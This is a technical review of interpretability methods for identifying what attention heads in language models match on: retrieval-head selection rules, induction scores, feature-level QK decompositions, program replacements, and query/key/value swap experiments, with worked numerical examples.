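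That is useful evidence, but a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit, as Gema and colleagues note in their derivation. Disabling such a head should do no harm even if the charge of circularity is right. The scaling makes this a serious possibility. In the example above, contributions of 58.3 from outside the needle lower the score by only 0.23, whereas lowering the answer's logit by 1 from inside the needle lowers the score by 1. A cleaner control would rank heads by their total positive contribution from outside the needle and disable the top of that list. The earlier finding that disabling LOCOS heads left simple sums and factual recall intact may be a better reply to the charge, because the model has to raise the right logit for those answers too.

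Disabling heads as a group also doesn't show much about each one. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching on two models. They ran a prompt with the needle removed or scrambled, replaced one head's output with its output from the intact prompt, and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score relative to the strongest alternative. The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by LOCOS had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Both lists came mostly from late layers. Several heads may do the same job, in which case restoring or removing any one of them changes little. A researcher who wants to test a single head for keyword matching should therefore patch that head first rather than rely on its LOCOS rank.

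### Heads for the prompt and heads for stored knowledge

The rules so far select heads that use the prompt, but other heads help mainly when the model answers from knowledge stored in its weights. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) used gradients to estimate how much each head contributes to each kind of answer. It called the two groups "context heads" and "memory heads" and suggested that they may be mutually exclusive.

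Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, made a similar division. In one of their examples, the prompt says that Mike Tyson was a firefighter and then asks what he has worked as. "Firefighter" comes from the prompt and "boxer" from the weights. They traced each answer back through the model to give every head a share of the credit, or relevance, and scored head h by

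D_h = (average relevance with a false context) − (average relevance with no context)

The first average covers false answers taken from the prompt, and the second covers correct answers recalled from the weights. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues chose the heads using one set of questions, then tested them on both that set and another. Disabling 20 in-context heads hurt answers from the prompt about as much as disabling 100 heads chosen by attention, as Wu and colleagues did.

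Disabling in-context heads also hurt answers from stored knowledge, although disabling parametric heads had little effect on answers from the prompt. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to in-context heads that process the question, which is necessary for both kinds of answer. They therefore distinguish task heads, whose relevance falls on the question, from retrieval heads, whose relevance falls on the answer in the text. Relevance on the question peaks in middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaks later.

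To check the retrieval heads, the experimenters inserted the title of a poem into a short biography and increased the heads' attention to it. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced the title with a recall of 93%, compared with 16% when they did the same with random heads. This shows that the heads copy what they attend to, but not how they would have chosen the title, because the experimenters set the attention themselves.

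The division affects which heads are worth testing for the keywords-as-cues hypothesis. Heads chosen on a needle test may play only a small part in Dinh and colleagues' test on memorised books, so the hypothesis about recall could still be true even if those heads don't match keywords. Likewise, a negative result for heads that matter only in recall would leave open whether the heads used in a needle test match keywords.

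### Keeping the selection from deciding the result

Choosing and testing heads on the same examples favours heads that scored well by luck. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies how models count items in long texts, avoids this by splitting the inputs. In one task, it used 167 cases to choose heads in a Qwen model and another 83 to test them. But splitting a dataset doesn't remove a bias that all its examples share. If every question repeats words from its needle, the held-out questions will too. A test of keyword matching should choose heads on a task where the question and needle share words, test them on a task where they don't, and then do the reverse.

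Which heads to test also depends on the kind of content being retrieved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, hid a six-digit number in videos, either spoken aloud or shown on screen. Across eight models, 69% to 83% of the top heads were the same whether the number was spoken or shown. The rankings agreed less when the target was a natural image instead of a number. So heads chosen with random codes may be the wrong ones to test for names or events.

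Wang and colleagues also corrected for attention that has nothing to do with the question. They ran each text again with an uninformative question and subtracted the attention the evidence received in that run. A head that always attends to unusual strings will score high on a passphrase test without this correction and near zero with it.

Random heads make a fair comparison only if they come from the same layers as the selected ones. Gema and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the whole model. In a model with 36 layers, a uniform draw of 50 heads puts only about eight in layers 29 to 34, where the highest LOCOS scores lie. Some of the damage could therefore come from disabling so many heads in a few late layers. Wang and colleagues instead disabled the same number of heads in each layer, drawn from outside the selected set, and repeated the draw three times. The effect of the selected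 heads is then

E = r̄ − t

where t is the score with those heads disabled and r̄ is the average score over the random draws. For spoken numbers in the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy from 98.3% to zero, while the matched draws left it at 96.9%, so E was 96.9 points. Matching becomes difficult when the selected set takes up most of a layer. In one test in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a layer had so few other heads left that the control had to include two of the selected ones.

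A result should hold under at least two selection rules. Bayram first selected heads by how often their largest attention weight fell anywhere on the needle, then repeated the analysis with a stricter copying score. Only 22% of the heads selected by either rule in Qwen2.5-7B were selected by both, compared with 47% in OLMo-2. The number of heads selected also varied, from 81 to 95 in OLMo-2 depending on the lengths of the texts. In Qwen, the finding that retrieval depends on the slow-turning dimensions of rotary encoding was still at least as strong under the second rule. In Mistral, the comparison with other heads failed under the first rule but gave a clear result under the second.

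A small overlap can also make two selection rules look more different than they are, because a cut-off separates heads whose scores differ only slightly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. The top 2% under each rule were mostly different heads, but heads that ranked high under one rule also tended to score well under the other. Reporting the correlation between scores across all heads alongside the overlap would show whether two rules score heads very differently or differ mainly in which heads pass the cut-off.

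## Measuring what a head's queries and keys match on

The simplest way to see what a head matches on is to remove meaning from the text. Olsson and colleagues did this to define induction heads, using a random string of tokens followed by a repeat of it. A head that consistently finds the right place in the first copy must be using the tokens themselves or their positions.

Two scores summarise the result. The duplicate-token score is a head's average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the same token in the first. The induction score is its average weight on the token that came right after that first occurrence. Suppose the string is "blue fork rain blue fork rain" and a head has these weights:

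| Attending from | Weight on the same word in the first copy | Weight on the token after it |
|---|---|---|
| Second "blue" | 0.05 | 0.60 (first "fork") |
| Second "fork" | 0.10 | 0.70 (first "rain") |
| Second "rain" | 0.03 | 0.50 (second "blue") |

The induction score is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.50)/3 = 0.60, and the duplicate-token score is 0.18/3 = 0.06. This head mostly reads one token past the match, as an induction head does. A high value on either score is evidence of keyword matching, but the key that represents the matched word "blue" is at "blue" itself if the duplicate-token score is high, and at the next token, "fork", if the induction score is high.

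The repeated string has to be long. With only three tokens in each copy, a head that always reads two tokens back would get a perfect induction score without matching anything. With 200 tokens in each copy, a head that reads a fixed distance back would need that distance to be exactly 199 tokens, and changing the length between runs would lower its score.

A long repeated string also differs from a keyword search. By the middle of the second copy, the current token and the hundred before it all match the first copy, while a question and a needle may share only one word. A head that responds to a hundred matching tokens may ignore a single match. Repeating single tokens among fresh random ones would be closer to a keyword search.

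### Sixteen heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Ma and colleagues measured both scores on the heads used by HeadMem, a system that lets a model answer questions about a long text without rereading all of it. HeadMem stores compressed keys from a few heads. For each question, it compares those heads' queries with the stored keys to select 2,048 tokens, and the model rereads only those.

They chose the heads using 80 questions about 16,000-token texts. The questions came from five tasks: two kinds of needle test, a task that follows chains of variable assignments, and two collections of ordinary questions about real paragraphs. For each token of a question, they measured how much of a head's attention fell on the answer, then averaged over tokens, questions and tasks. They kept the 16 highest-scoring of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. These 16 lie between layers 2 and 27.

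Two features of this set-up help in studying matching. The model processed each question on its own, so the queries could not contain anything from the text. Ma and colleagues also computed the scores without the rotation that encodes position, so the distance between question and answer did not directly affect them.

On repeated strings of 200 random tokens, the 16 heads averaged an induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all 1,024 heads, the induction score and the selection score had a rank correlation of 0.70, so heads that attended more to answers also tended to be better at induction.

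The pattern also held for ordinary questions. Ma and colleagues measured where a question's content words attended when those words also occurred in the text. In the 16 heads, 8.99% of this attention went to the positions right after the matching words, compared with 0.38% in the other heads and about 0.05% expected by chance. Mistral-7B's selected heads showed a weaker version of the pattern, with 3.78% compared with 0.19%.

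Qwen2.5-7B was different. Its selected heads had a lower average induction score than its other heads (0.009 compared with 0.039) but a higher duplicate-token score (0.153 compared with 0.018). On ordinary questions, they put 7.01% of a matched word's attention on the matching word itself, compared with 0.31% for other heads. Measuring only induction would have missed that these heads match words.

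These are group averages, so they don't show that all 16 heads match words. Three heads with perfect induction scores and thirteen with scores of zero would average 0.19. Even in these 16 heads, about 90% of a matched word's attention went somewhere other than the position after a match.

Word matching is also enough to find most of the answers in these tasks. In development tests on texts of 32,000 tokens, BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, selected the answer for 78% of questions. The 16 heads together selected it for 80%, and the top head alone, in layer 2, for 82%. These differences mean little with only 16 questions per task.

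However, HeadMem's score depended heavily on which heads were selected. When Ma and colleagues selected heads again without the two collections of ordinary questions, 11 of the 16 stayed the same, but the score at 32,000 tokens fell from 74.8 to 27.2. The new set included neither of the original layer-2 heads.

### What masking the sixteen heads did

Ma and colleagues then tested whether the model needs these heads when it reads the whole text normally. They set the heads' output to zero on 20 texts of 32,000 tokens, with eight questions per text. For comparison, they masked random sets with the same number of heads from each layer.

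| Model | Heads masked | Score with none masked | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

The selected heads clearly matter, but masking three of the 23 random sets of 16 heads did at least as much damage in Llama. The five random sets that did the most damage were the only ones that contained head 9 or head 11 of layer 8. Masking head 9 alone lowered the score by 17 points, and masking head 11 alone lowered it by about 10, though the second result is less certain. Masking each of six other heads from the random sets lowered it by less than one point.

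Neither of the two layer-8 heads was among the 16. So a head can be very important for answering even if it attends little from the question to the answer. It might prepare the queries or keys that other heads use, or act only once the model starts to write. The evidence about the 16 heads is no reason to think that these two match words.

### Finding a needle that shares no words with the question

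Ma and colleagues write that the selected heads "miss evidence that shares no token with the question". Yet HeadMem did well on NoLiMa, where the needle and the question share almost no words. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it scored 34.8, which was 24.2 points above BM25 and about the same as the 31.7 that Llama got by reading the whole text. If the heads only matched words, they should have failed along with BM25.

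The paper gives no explanation. Its appendix on NoLiMa reports the scores, including only 16.6 for the two layer-2 heads alone. Ma and colleagues conclude from that result that this kind of retrieval needs more heads. In the appendix on the heads' mechanism, they measure matching on random strings and on words that occur in the text, so those measurements don't show how the heads handle needles that share no words with the question.

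The claim that the heads miss such evidence rests on a third appendix, about chains of variable assignments. A text might contain "A = 12345", "B = A" and "C = B" in different places, and the question asks which variables have the value 12345. Only the first statement shares the number with the question. HeadMem's selection never contained all five statements of a chain. When Ma and colleagues added all five by hand, Llama's score on 128,000-token texts rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

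HeadMem fails here because finding "C = B" takes several lookups in a row, each depending on the last, and HeadMem performs only one. "C = B" is not related in meaning to 12345, so this is not a failure to match meaning. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and the sentence about missing evidence is too broad. The success on NoLiMa still needs explaining, and there are at least three possibilities.

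The comparison with BM25 exaggerates HeadMem's success, but HeadMem still selected the needle far more often than chance, so something in the heads was finding it. A selection of 2,048 tokens covers about a quarter of an 8,000-token text, so a random selection would include the needle up to a quarter of the time. BM25's selection included it only 16% of the time, which suggests that the few words it could match led it away from the needle. HeadMem's included it 73% of the time. On texts of 32,000 tokens, where chance is about 6%, BM25 never selected the needle and HeadMem selected it for 36% of questions.

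The layer-2 heads may match words while some of the later ones match meanings. The group would then have a high average induction score and still find the opera house from a question about Dresden. The drop from 34.8 to 16.6 with only the layer-2 heads fits this explanation. Measuring each head's induction score and its attention to NoLiMa needles would test it directly.

The heads may also attend to the needle because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. A sentence about Yuki stands out in a book that isn't about her, and a head that attends to odd sentences would find it whatever the question was. Ma and colleagues have evidence that this happens on other tasks. They checked whether the selection for one question also contained the answers to other questions about the same text. On one kind of needle test, it always did, because all the needles had the same form. On ordinary questions about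 paragraphs, the selection at 32,000 tokens contained the right answer for 69% to 100% of questions but the answers to other questions only 21% to 24% of the time, so the heads did respond to the question there. Running the same check on NoLiMa, with an unrelated question in place of the Dresden one, would show how much of the 73% depends on the question.

### Attention to longer matches

If a head matched single keywords, it should attend equally to every earlier occurrence of a word, apart from the effect of distance. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested something close to this by measuring how Mistral-7B's attention changes with the length of the matching string. The test used 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels.

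For each current token and each earlier position, Oskin counted how many tokens in a row match when the text is read backwards from the current token and from the token before the earlier position. Suppose a passage contains "in the old mill" and "an old friend", and the model has now reached "in the old" again. The match before "friend" has length 1, because only "old" agrees. The match before "mill" has a length of at least 3. The measure of attention, called lift, is

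lift = attention on the position / the head's average attention at that distance

so a lift of 1 means no preference. Dividing by the average at the same distance prevents a general preference for nearby tokens from looking like a match. Oskin also left out attention sinks, which took 60% of all attention.

| Where the head attends | Match of 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token after the match | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
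| The last matching token itself | 1.72 | 3.80 | 5.6 |

These figures average over all 1,024 heads, and individual heads can be far more selective. In one head in layer 18, the lift for the token after the match was 20.7 for a single matching token and 176.3 for two. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for one matching token, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high for longer matches.

Part of this growth with match length may come from which words are matched. Most single-token matches involve common words such as "the", which occur so often that each occurrence gets only a small share of the attention. Longer matches are more likely to involve names and other rare words, whose attention is split among fewer occurrences. A head that compared only one word could therefore show some growth with match length. Comparing different occurrences of the same word in the same passage would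 remove this effect.

Oskin made such a comparison for 16 heads in the middle and later layers. These heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and the word after the occurrence they attend to most is a good predictor of the model's next word. Oskin compared the heads' choices with a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match. The two agreed about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice predicted the next word correctly and the rule's choice didn't. In almost four-fifths of those cases, the words just before the heads' chosen occurrence did not match at all.

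In one example, the model had reached "to pay the" and the heads favoured the earlier "the" in "to tell the coach". "The" is a poor keyword, and the useful information was that both phrases belonged to a scene about a coach. The heads' choice among identical words therefore depended on something other than the word itself. Oskin considered only earlier occurrences of the current token, so the analysis could not reveal a head that matched two different words.

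Word matches also accounted for little of the model's attention overall. Excluding attention to sinks, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current token, and 1.5% went to earlier occurrences of the current token. About half went to the current token and the 64 before it. Most heads did several things at once, and the typical head gave less than a quarter of its attention to the kind of position it attended to most. "Keyword matching" may therefore be a better description of something a head does some of the time than of a type of head.

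### Splitting a score into features

The measurements so far are based on tokens, although a head actually compares vectors. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for examining this vector comparison using features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network has learned to pick out. Each feature tends to be active on text with some recognisable property, such as "the current word is a city" or "this line ends in a rhyme".

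If the residual stream at the current position is roughly a sum of features f_m with strengths a_m, and the stream at the earlier position is a sum of features g_n with strengths b_n, then the score, leaving out the scaling, splits into one term for each pair:

score ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_n)

The part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and measures how strongly the head connects the two features. A researcher can calculate every term and see which pairs produced the score. In a literal induction head, the largest term should pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token is X".

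Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used this method on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 and found a head that matches more loosely than a literal induction head. In a poem with no earlier "gleam", the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired an "ee" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction, and the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit.

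A made-up example shows how the calculation separates a sound from a word. Suppose the query at "gleam" contains "the current word is gleam" with strength 2 and "ee sound at the end of a line" with strength 3. The key at the line break contains "the previous word is dream" and "line break after an ee sound", each with strength 2.

| Query feature | Key feature | Strength of connection | Contribution to score |
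|---|---|---|---|
| Current word is "gleam" | Previous word is "dream" | 0.1 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Current word is "gleam" | Line break after "ee" | 0 | 0 |
| "Ee" sound at line end | Previous word is "dream" | 0.2 | 3 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| "Ee" sound at line end | Line break after "ee" | 1.0 | 3 × 2 × 1.0 = 6.0 |

The sound pair contributes 6.0 of the total 7.6, or 79%. A rhyme is not a repeated word or a related meaning, so this head fits neither of the two main accounts.

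Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". These heads resemble the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues. In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers were fuzzier. The usual induction score doesn't capture this difference because it counts only identical tokens. The rhyming head also performs ordinary induction, so a test with repeated words would misclassify it as only a keyword matcher.

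Another head shows why similar vectors don't guarantee a high score. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was foreign. From the country's name, the head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities were somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The query and key matrices reversed this relation, giving an average of −0.47. Someone who compared only the residual streams, as a quick test for meaning matching, would have wrongly predicted that the head favors the country's own cities.

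The same head also showed that the token at a position can be misleading. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. A researcher looking only at the words would have missed this and dismissed the link as noise. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

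One weakness of feature analysis is that the largest term may be only a small part of the score. Ma and colleagues split the scores of their top layer-2 head in the same way and found that the leading pair usually linked the question's word to positions after that word, which supports their view that the head matches words. But the five largest pairs together made up only about 9% of the positive contributions. The rest was spread over many pairs, which could in principle include matches between related meanings.

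An explanation that fits several examples can also fail on others. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Researchers can now look for such exceptions in many models with the public version of HeadVis, which covers more than 36,000 heads (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

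### Replacing a head with a program

A description such as "this head looks for the same word" is vague until someone turns it into a rule that predicts every attention weight. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write such rules. They showed it examples of a head's attention on simple children's stories and asked for a short Python program that would take a sentence and produce the same pattern. The program receives only the text, not the vectors of the model being studied.

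They measured the fit between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â by their overlap:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program predicts 1, 0 and 0. Taking the smaller value at each position gives a sum of 0.7, and taking the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is the first sum divided by the second, about 0.54, even though the program correctly predicts which position gets the most weight.

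For each head, Hayes and colleagues searched the whole collection of programs for the best fit. They report average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives lower figures of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. In GPT-2, the best-fitting program was written for a different head 96% of the time, so a good fit doesn't mean that a program captures what is distinctive about a head. Many of the best-fitting programs only attend to the first token, the usual attention sink.

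The more demanding test is to replace the head's QK circuit with the program and run the model. The program sets the attention weights, while the head's value and output matrices are unchanged. If a program that only looks for repeated words could replace the QK circuit without hurting the model's performance, word matching would be enough to explain where that head needs to attend, at least on the texts tested.

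Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best-fitting heads, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

Setting heads to zero is a better comparison, because forcing a head to read the wrong positions can be much worse than removing it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did less damage than zeroing at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which the model hardly needs. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 did about as well with heads removed as with programs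 in their place, until about half of its heads were affected.

Hayes and colleagues weren't looking for keyword matching, so their results provide little evidence about it. In the example instructions they published, they ask for patterns based on position and grammar and do not mention repeated words. But their method is well suited to testing for keyword matching. A researcher could write one program that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the same word, and another that also accepts synonyms from a thesaurus. Running each program in place of the same head, on texts with some repeated words replaced by synonyms, would show which rule is enough to maintain the model's performance.

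### Where a head reads and what the answer needs

Induction scores, lift and feature pairs describe where a head reads and why its score is high there. None of them shows that the model's answer depends on that reading, because the model may rely on another head that found the same passage. Unlike LOCOS, they also don't measure what the head writes.

Masking a head or replacing it with a program tests what the model needs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how such interventions became a key method for establishing causes in transformers. But masking removes everything a head does. If the rhyming head in Haiku were masked and the model's poems got worse, the cause could be the loss of its rhyme matches or of its ordinary word matches. To find out which match an answer depends on, an experimenter has to change the query or the key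 and leave the rest of the head unchanged.

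## Swapping queries, keys and values between prompts

A swap uses two prompts with different answers, an original and a donor. The experimenter runs the model on both, then replaces some of the queries, keys or values in the original run with the donor's. If the model then gives the donor's answer, the replaced vectors were enough to change the answer.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that every vector has a counterpart. The experimenter then chooses the layers, heads and positions to swap. If K′ and V′ are the donor's keys and values, and Q, K and V belong to the original, a head's output becomes:

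| Swap | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| Keys only | softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V |
| Values only | softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V′ |
| Keys and values | softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V′ |

Swapping the keys changes the attention weights but not the content that the head can pass on, and swapping the values does the reverse. Swapping both leaves only the query from the original prompt.

*Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) applies a careful version of this procedure to one layer at a time. In one task, the prompt contains eight labelled reviews and a new review to classify, and the donor prompt has the same reviews with their labels flipped. The experimenters checked that the two prompts had the same length and the same tokens outside the spans they planned to swap. They kept the original query, fixed the prompts and spans in advance, and did not drop prompts that the model got wrong.

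Swap experiments should record how often the model gives the original prompt's answer and how often it gives the donor's. Suppose a key swap lowers the share of original answers from 100% to 35%. The swap has redirected the model if the other 65% are the donor's answers, but it has only disrupted the model if they are neither prompt's answer. Many kinds of damage could cause that disruption.

### Swaps on factual prompts

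Dinh and colleagues took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual and counterfactual prompts with similar structures but different answers. They paired each factual prompt with every counterfactual prompt of the same token length, then swapped the keys, the values or both. They swapped vectors only for the prompt, and the model used its own again after generating one token. They counted a response as correct if its first word matched the expected answer.

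The experiment used seven models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen, Phi and GPT-NeoX families. Swapping the values alone produced the donor's answer in about 50% of cases in OLMo 2 and up to 90% in Qwen2.5. Swapping keys and values together produced it in 100% of cases in every model. Swapping the keys alone did not produce the donor's answer, but the models gave the original answer only about 30% to 40% of the time.

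Dinh and colleagues interpret these results as support for Hypothesis 1, their claim about the separate roles of queries, keys and values. On this reading, a key swap causes a retrieval failure because the content is still there but the model can't find it. A value swap causes a hallucination, since the model finds a match but outputs the wrong content.

The value swaps support the claim that values carry content, although the attention formula already implies much of this. But the content need not have been stored in the values. The answer to a CounterFact prompt is not in the prompt, so the model must recall it from its weights, and the values may only carry what earlier layers have recalled.

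The comparison with hallucination is weaker. Dinh and colleagues conjectured that models hallucinate when matching works but the content is missing. In a value swap, the experimenter replaces the content rather than removing it, and the model correctly reports the replacement. The swap can make a model give a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise the same way.

### The same swaps in a single head

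This does not yet show how the head selects a position. Suppose the original prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the donor is "The Colosseum is in", adding a word if needed to make the lengths equal. At the last token, a head gives the landmark a score of 4 and two other positions 0 each. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the landmark gets 54.6/56.6 of the attention, or 96%. The value at the landmark favours "Paris" in the original and "Rome" in the donor, and the other two values favour no city.

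If the head strictly matches words, its query represents "Eiffel", and the donor's key for "Colosseum" scores 0, so the three positions each get 33% of the weight. If the head matches the category "landmark", the donor's key scores 4, like the original. The score also stays at 4 if the head selects by position and the two landmarks are at the same position in their prompts. The table shows the weight on the landmark and the city that its value favours.

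| Swap | Word matching | Category or position matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96%, Paris | 96%, Paris |
| Keys only | 33%, Paris | 96%, Paris |
| Values only | 96%, Rome | 96%, Rome |
| Keys and values | 33%, Rome | 96%, Rome |

The value swap should give the same result under every account, so it can't show how the head's attention weights are set. If the head matches words, swapping both keys and values changes the weights. But the answer is probably "Rome" whether or not the head matches words, because none of its values favours "Paris" any more. An experimenter who records only the answer would therefore miss the change in weights.

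Only the key swap could change the answer under one account and not under the others. Even with that swap, an attention weight of 33% might be enough for the model to say "Paris", because the other two positions don't favour a different city. So an unchanged answer is poor evidence against word matching unless the experimenter also checks the attention weights.

In Dinh and colleagues' experiment, the key swap lowered factual accuracy, as strict word matching predicts. But a factual prompt of this kind mentions its subject, such as "Eiffel", only once, so the query at the end of the sentence can represent that word only if an earlier head has copied it there. The task is therefore quite different from a needle test in which the question repeats a word from the needle.

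The way they paired the prompts raises another problem, because two prompts of equal length can have their subjects in different places. Suppose the landmark is at position 2 in the original and at position 5 in the donor. After a key swap, a head that matches the category "landmark" will attend to position 5 and retrieve the original prompt's value there. It will not retrieve "Paris", even though it doesn't match by keyword.

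Using the same sentence template for both prompts removes this problem but leaves position uncontrolled. If the landmark is at the same position in both prompts, a head that matches the category and a head that always attends to that position respond identically to the swap. Distinguishing them requires another donor prompt with the landmark at a different position. After its keys are swapped in, the category-matching head would attend to the new position, while the positional head would still attend to the old one.

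### Why swapping both could hardly fail

The formulas above describe one head in one layer. In a full model, a swap in one layer changes the residual stream from which later layers compute their queries, keys and values. Dinh and colleagues do not specify which layers or heads they swapped vectors in, or whether later layers recomputed their vectors from the altered stream, and both choices affect what the 100% result means.

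Suppose an experiment replaced the keys and values in every layer with those from a donor run, let the model recompute its queries, and used two prompts that end in the same word, "in". At the last position, the first layer starts from the embedding of "in", so its query is the same as in the donor run. With the donor's keys and values, attention then produces the same output as in the donor run. The feed-forward network therefore receives the same input and adds the same result. The second layer then computes the donor's query too, and the same happens in every later layer.

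The model has now repeated the donor's computation at the last position exactly, so it must give the same answer. This would happen in any transformer, whatever its heads match on. If the two prompts end in different tokens, the answers may differ, but the final token is the only part of the original prompt that can still influence the model's answer.

The written formula keeps the original prompt's query, which, taken literally, could mean that the experimenters stored the queries from the original run and used them in every layer. Some of those queries might then represent "Eiffel" and be compared with keys from a prompt about the Colosseum. Dinh and colleagues describe the joint swap similarly, as a search for the nearest match among the donor's keys. But even this version would be weak evidence of a match because, as the example above shows, a head that matches nothing still passes on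 an average of the donor's values, which does not favour the original answer.

Recomputing the vectors also complicates the key swap. If the last token of the landmark's name is "Tower", an early head has to bring in "Eiffel" before the model can associate that position with Paris. The donor's keys may disrupt this step. The values at "Tower" in later layers would then contain little or nothing about Paris, so the model would have lost the content, not just access to it. The comparison with a word on the tip of the tongue works only if the values stay as they were in the original run. An experimenter can ensure this by storing those values and using them in every layer, or by swapping keys only in the layer under study and measuring that layer's output.

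Dinh and colleagues considered swapping queries equivalent to swapping keys and values, so they did not test it separately. For a single head's output, this is correct if the two prompts trade places, because running the original with the donor's keys and values gives softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V′, and so does running the donor with the original's query. But the head adds this output to the original's residual stream in the first case and to the donor's in the second. Later layers therefore receive different inputs, and the two experiments can end in different answers. Swapping the query alone can also be much more informative, as the rest of this section shows.

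### Replacing one key

Swapping more of a model between prompts leaves more possible explanations for the result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, swapped one key in one head. They studied how the model Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets in strings with four types of bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and a head in layer 14 tends to attend to that bracket.

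They replaced the key at that bracket with the key from the same position in another string, where the opening bracket was a different type. Over 6,212 pairs, average attention to the position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. The two keys had the same rotation, so the drop must have come from their content.

A different measurement on the same head supports the same conclusion. Pythia-1B rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions of each query and key. The head's largest attention weight fell on the correct bracket 17.6% of the time with all dimensions, 15.3% with only the unrotated ones, and 0.04% with only the rotated ones.

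So this head selects largely by content, but the experiment doesn't establish what that content is. The replacement key differs in bracket type, but it may also differ in other information from earlier layers, such as nesting depth. Nesting depth would help the head find the correct match, because a string often has several earlier brackets of the right type. A donor key from a bracket of the same type would show how much of the drop was due to type. If attention fell almost as far with that donor, the head would be relying on something else.

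Researchers can also copy a key from an intact run into a damaged one, as Cheng and colleagues did in the Qwen3.5-4B experiment described earlier. They found a similar pattern in six smaller set-ups, where restoring the key reversed between 83% and about 100% of the damage's effect. The 83% figure came from a model with 318 million parameters in which two attention layers shared the lookup, and it is the sum of the gains from restoring the key in each layer.

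Some of the controls are more informative than others. In the smaller models where the right answer's lead over a wrong one was measured, restoring the value recovered at most 0.17 logits of the 2.2 to 6.5 lost. That is good evidence that the damage affected the match and not the content. Restoring a key at another position reduced the lead in three of the models, so an intact key doesn't help at just any position. Restoring the query had no effect, but this is weak evidence, because the damage was at the earlier position and the query had probably lost nothing.

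### Moving a match from words to categories

Restoring a key shows that it matters, but not whether it matches by word or by meaning. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used the small model whose word embeddings they had retrained to retrieve by category. They put queries, keys and values from the retrained version into the initial version, which matched words literally.

| Moved into the literal version | Accuracy at retrieving by category |
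|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Values | 36.1% |
| Keys | 50.6% |
| Queries | 62.0% |
| Queries and keys | 100.0% |

Swapping queries and keys together transferred the whole ability, and swapping values transferred none of it. Swapping only queries or only keys helped partly, because the swapped vectors were compared with vectors that still represented individual words. A partial effect from swapping only keys therefore doesn't imply that the keys contain only part of what the head needs. A key can contain a word's category and still score poorly if the query doesn't represent the category in a compatible way.

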